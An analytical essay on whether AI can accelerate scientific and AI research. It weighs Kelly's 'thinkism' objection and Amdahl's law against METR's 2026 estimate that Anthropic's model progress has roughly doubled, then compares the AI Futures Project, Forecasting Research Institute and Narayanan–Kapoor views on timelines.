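Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a well-known objection in 2008 to the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he accepts that people will probably build a machine smarter than themselves. He imagines that it appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

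Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody knows exactly how cells age, and a machine that read every biology paper ever written still wouldn't find measurements that no one has made. Somebody has to do the experiments, and a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about particles without a collider, he writes. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which takes calendar time. (Lee's argument about simulated surgery is similar.)

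Kelly expects AI to speed up scientific discovery, perhaps significantly, but thinks that something like immortality would still take many generations of experiments on living things.

Kelly probably underestimates how much can be learned from existing data. He mocks a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins from structures that laboratories had already published. But those laboratories had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 structures, so the case also supports Kelly's view that somebody has to collect the data first.

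*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, make it more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. One laboratory robot could carry out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. The reply also suggests that we may not need to understand ageing completely, because it might be enough to repair the damage faster than it builds up.

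Its other main argument is that intelligent observers need surprisingly little data. In one study, half of the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was six pixels by seven, but only because they had already seen his portrait. A few pixels are enough to pick out a face from a known set, but a biologist studying ageing may need a fact that isn't in any known set. The reply has a stronger example in hot-air balloons. Ancient civilisations had the materials to build them but lacked the idea, and the first historic flight was in 1783.

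*Think Twice* also assumes that machines could think ten million times faster than people. That figure comes from the misleading clock-speed comparison, but the paper's argument about experiments doesn't depend on it.

The reply works well against Kelly's "many generations", but less well against experiments that take a fixed amount of time. A laboratory can test a drug on 1,000 mice at once, but finding out whether the drug makes them live longer still takes a couple of years, and for people it takes decades. A blood test that predicts lifespan would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to check it against actual lifespans.

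### Amdahl's law

The disagreement becomes easier to measure with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 pointed out how little extra processors help with a job that is partly sequential. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the experiments still take 10 days. The project becomes 9.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 10 times faster. If thinking takes up 99 of the 100 days, the project becomes about 91 times faster. Kelly suspects that thinking is only a small part of science. If it is 20% of the work, making it 1,000 times faster makes science 1.25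 times faster.

The law assumes that fast thinkers run the same experiments as slow ones, which is probably wrong. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half of the compounds together and testing the mixture reveals which half contains the right one. Repeating this with the half that contains it finds the compound in 10 tests, provided the compounds don't interfere with one another. If similar planning cut the experiments in the first project from 10 days to one, the project would be about 92 times faster rather than 9.9.

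Better planning could reduce the time scientists spend on experiments, so a sceptic can't use the current amount to set a limit on how fast research could go. But planning can't eliminate experiments, and some can't be shortened at all.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* warns that tasks AI speeds up only a little may become bottlenecks that limit growth.

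### When the experiments run on computers

AI research should be less vulnerable to Kelly's objection than biology, because nothing has to grow or heal. In a typical experiment, researchers train one network with a new idea and one without it, then compare the two, so faster training means faster experiments. But the number of chips still limits testing. If an AI thinks of a thousand times as many ideas, a company with the same data centre can't test a thousand times as many at the same scale.

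How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when more of one input easily makes up for less of another. For research labour L and computing power for experiments C, both set to 1 at the start, a standard formula for the rate of progress is

(½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ)

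The following results assume that the two inputs have equal weight and that C stays the same. (An elasticity of 0 or 1 is a limiting case of the formula.)

| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0: each idea needs a fixed amount of compute | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half of the time spent on thinking. Using Amdahl's law to predict the pace of AI research therefore assumes that thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. Progress has a ceiling at any elasticity below 1, but not at 1 or above.

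In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity with data from four AI companies. Their basic model gave 2.58. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could support at the size of the largest current models, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero. The same data therefore support either no ceiling or a complete bottleneck, depending on whether small experiments are good enough.

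There is evidence on each side of that question. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so researchers running only small tests could have badly underestimated one of the most important ideas in the field. On the other hand, researchers can use scaling laws to predict the results of large experiments from a series of small ones, and careful ones can catch bugs before a run or stop a failing run early. Better algorithms also help, because a discovery that halves the compute needed to train a given network lets the same data centre test twice as many variants of it.

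Most of the 2026 estimates use an elasticity of 1, or something close to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI progress as a whole to double in speed:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs. If each used to contribute half and the growth in training runs doesn't change, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
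2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues who have to coordinate. Other estimates are somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about eightfold.

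Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her calculation surprisingly well. But self-reports are unreliable. In METR's early 2025 trial, the developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, although it had slowed them down.

Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, looks at output instead. Anthropic reported in 2026 that each contributor was adding about eight times as much code per day as before AI. If other work took up half of researchers' time and was a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, unless some of the new code was wasted. The eightfold rise therefore counts against the strictest kind of bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how useful the extra code was.

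### METR's findings at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on its models, compute and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

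The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

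The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which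 AI helps to build better AI.) This is a serious loss, because the analysis of bottlenecks bears directly on the dispute about experiments.

Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could support a less dramatic account, in which progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. The case for steady acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

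The strongest criticism concerns compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is compute for experiments. Doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if this compute stays fixed, but only 2 times if it doubles too. In that case, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

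This would change forecasts, because a company can copy an AI researcher almost for free but has to buy chips. Still, if the extra experiments are worth running because of AI, some of the credit for them should go to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September that laboratories publish how they divide their compute. Regular figures like these could help settle the question.

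Anthropic's measurements show that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that people still lead most of that work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### What Google DeepMind reported

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, reached a different conclusion about the company. On AI research, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI had automated some components of the research while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more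 compute and organisational investment.

This is what Amdahl's law would predict if writing code was never the slow part. It is also consistent with METR's result, since the companies may organise their research differently and each used its own index.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That would include a debugging assistant, so his statement needn't contradict the October finding. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the company hasn't published a new measurement.

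### Whether specified research is enough

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind of evidence that people who doubt networks distrust most. Understanding AI criticized METR's earlier tests for the same reason. The doubters could accept that progress has doubled and still question whether it has doubled on the kinds of tasks that matter to them.

Much of AI research, though, is well specified. A program can score attempts to make training run faster, reach a given loss with less compute or find a bug in a network. A failed experiment also wastes only compute, so this work suits reinforcement learning. AI could therefore speed up much of AI research and begin to improve itself, even if the doubt about networks is right and they remain poor at running shops.

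The open-ended parts of research might limit how far AI self-improvement can go. These include deciding which question is worth months of compute and noticing that an exciting result is an artefact. GPT-6 Astra missed such an artefact when it presented the product of its own faulty set-up to Epoch AI as a discovery. If people have to do these parts, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up research overall (Amdahl's law), though even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary.

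It is harder to say whether progress on scored goals would produce a machine that is good at work nobody can score. The history of language models suggests that it could, since next-token prediction is a scored goal and gave them abilities that nobody had specified. AI researchers could also work directly on reducing the number of examples a network needs before it can do an unfamiliar job. That number can be measured, so a research system could try to reduce it.

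But to get that number, somebody has to decide whether the network did the job well. For a business strategy, that may take a year, and by then the market has changed. Quick substitutes, such as the AI judge of freelance projects, are too easy to satisfy. This connects the two doubts, because waiting for judgements slows progress in the same way as waiting for Kelly's experiments. A company could face this delay when it tries to extend self-improvement from AI research to everything else.

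Records of failed businesses and successful treatments already contain some of those judgements, and a machine that learned efficiently would need fewer new ones. So progress could still spread rapidly to other fields despite slow feedback, but because of that feedback, faster AI research alone isn't enough to show that it would.

### Three views of the future

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's findings as its most important new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human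 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The simplest of their methods extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up further automation, gives a median of February 2027. All of these forecasts start from measured progress, unlike the old ones, which were based on the brain's speed.

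The model is a weak point, because in August its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and discarded the rest. If the model was wrong about the past three months, the few futures they kept may be wrong about the next three. The researchers looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

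The predicted dates have also moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues then considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the story's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. However, they put the speed-up from AI itself five months ahead of the story.

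By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At that time the group relied largely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what length would correspond to automating a programmer's whole job, or whether any finite length would. They switched to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which avoid this problem of specified tasks but depend partly on self-reports.

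In April and May 2026, before METR's findings, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader group when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The group included superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

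In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the whole picture is mistaken. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. In the same way, they argue, after a better model is invented, people still have to build products with it, find out where it fails, and change their organisations and laws. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events, because the limits there are mostly chance and missing information, which faster thinking doesn't remove.

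| View | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Large economic effects, but no sudden superintelligence | Over decades |

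Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are of different events. A machine could be able to do a doctor's job in 2028, but hospitals might take another 20 years to let it. The AI Futures Project's dates are for when AI will be capable of the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about when people will adopt it. This difference can't explain the gap of about 20 years between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel, because both predicted what AI would be able to do.

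METR's findings may explain part of that gap, because the panel answered six months before the findings were available. The findings would do little to change Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they could accept that AI research has doubled in speed and still argue that research was never the bottleneck.

The fast and slow views differ most clearly in how much of the remaining progress they assume needs feedback from the world that can't be hurried. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is 20 years away at the old pace and that AI makes research ten times faster. If 5% of the progress depends on slow feedback, that part takes one year and the rest takes 1.9, for a total of about three years. If half depends on it, the total is 11 years. If 90% does, the total is more than 18 years, so the tenfold speed-up saves less than two.

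Nobody has measured that share. If it is small, results on open-ended work should speed up along with Anthropic's index, and if it is large, they should lag further behind. We can't yet tell from the Remote Labor Index which is true, because it began only in October 2025 and has no earlier rate of increase for comparison.
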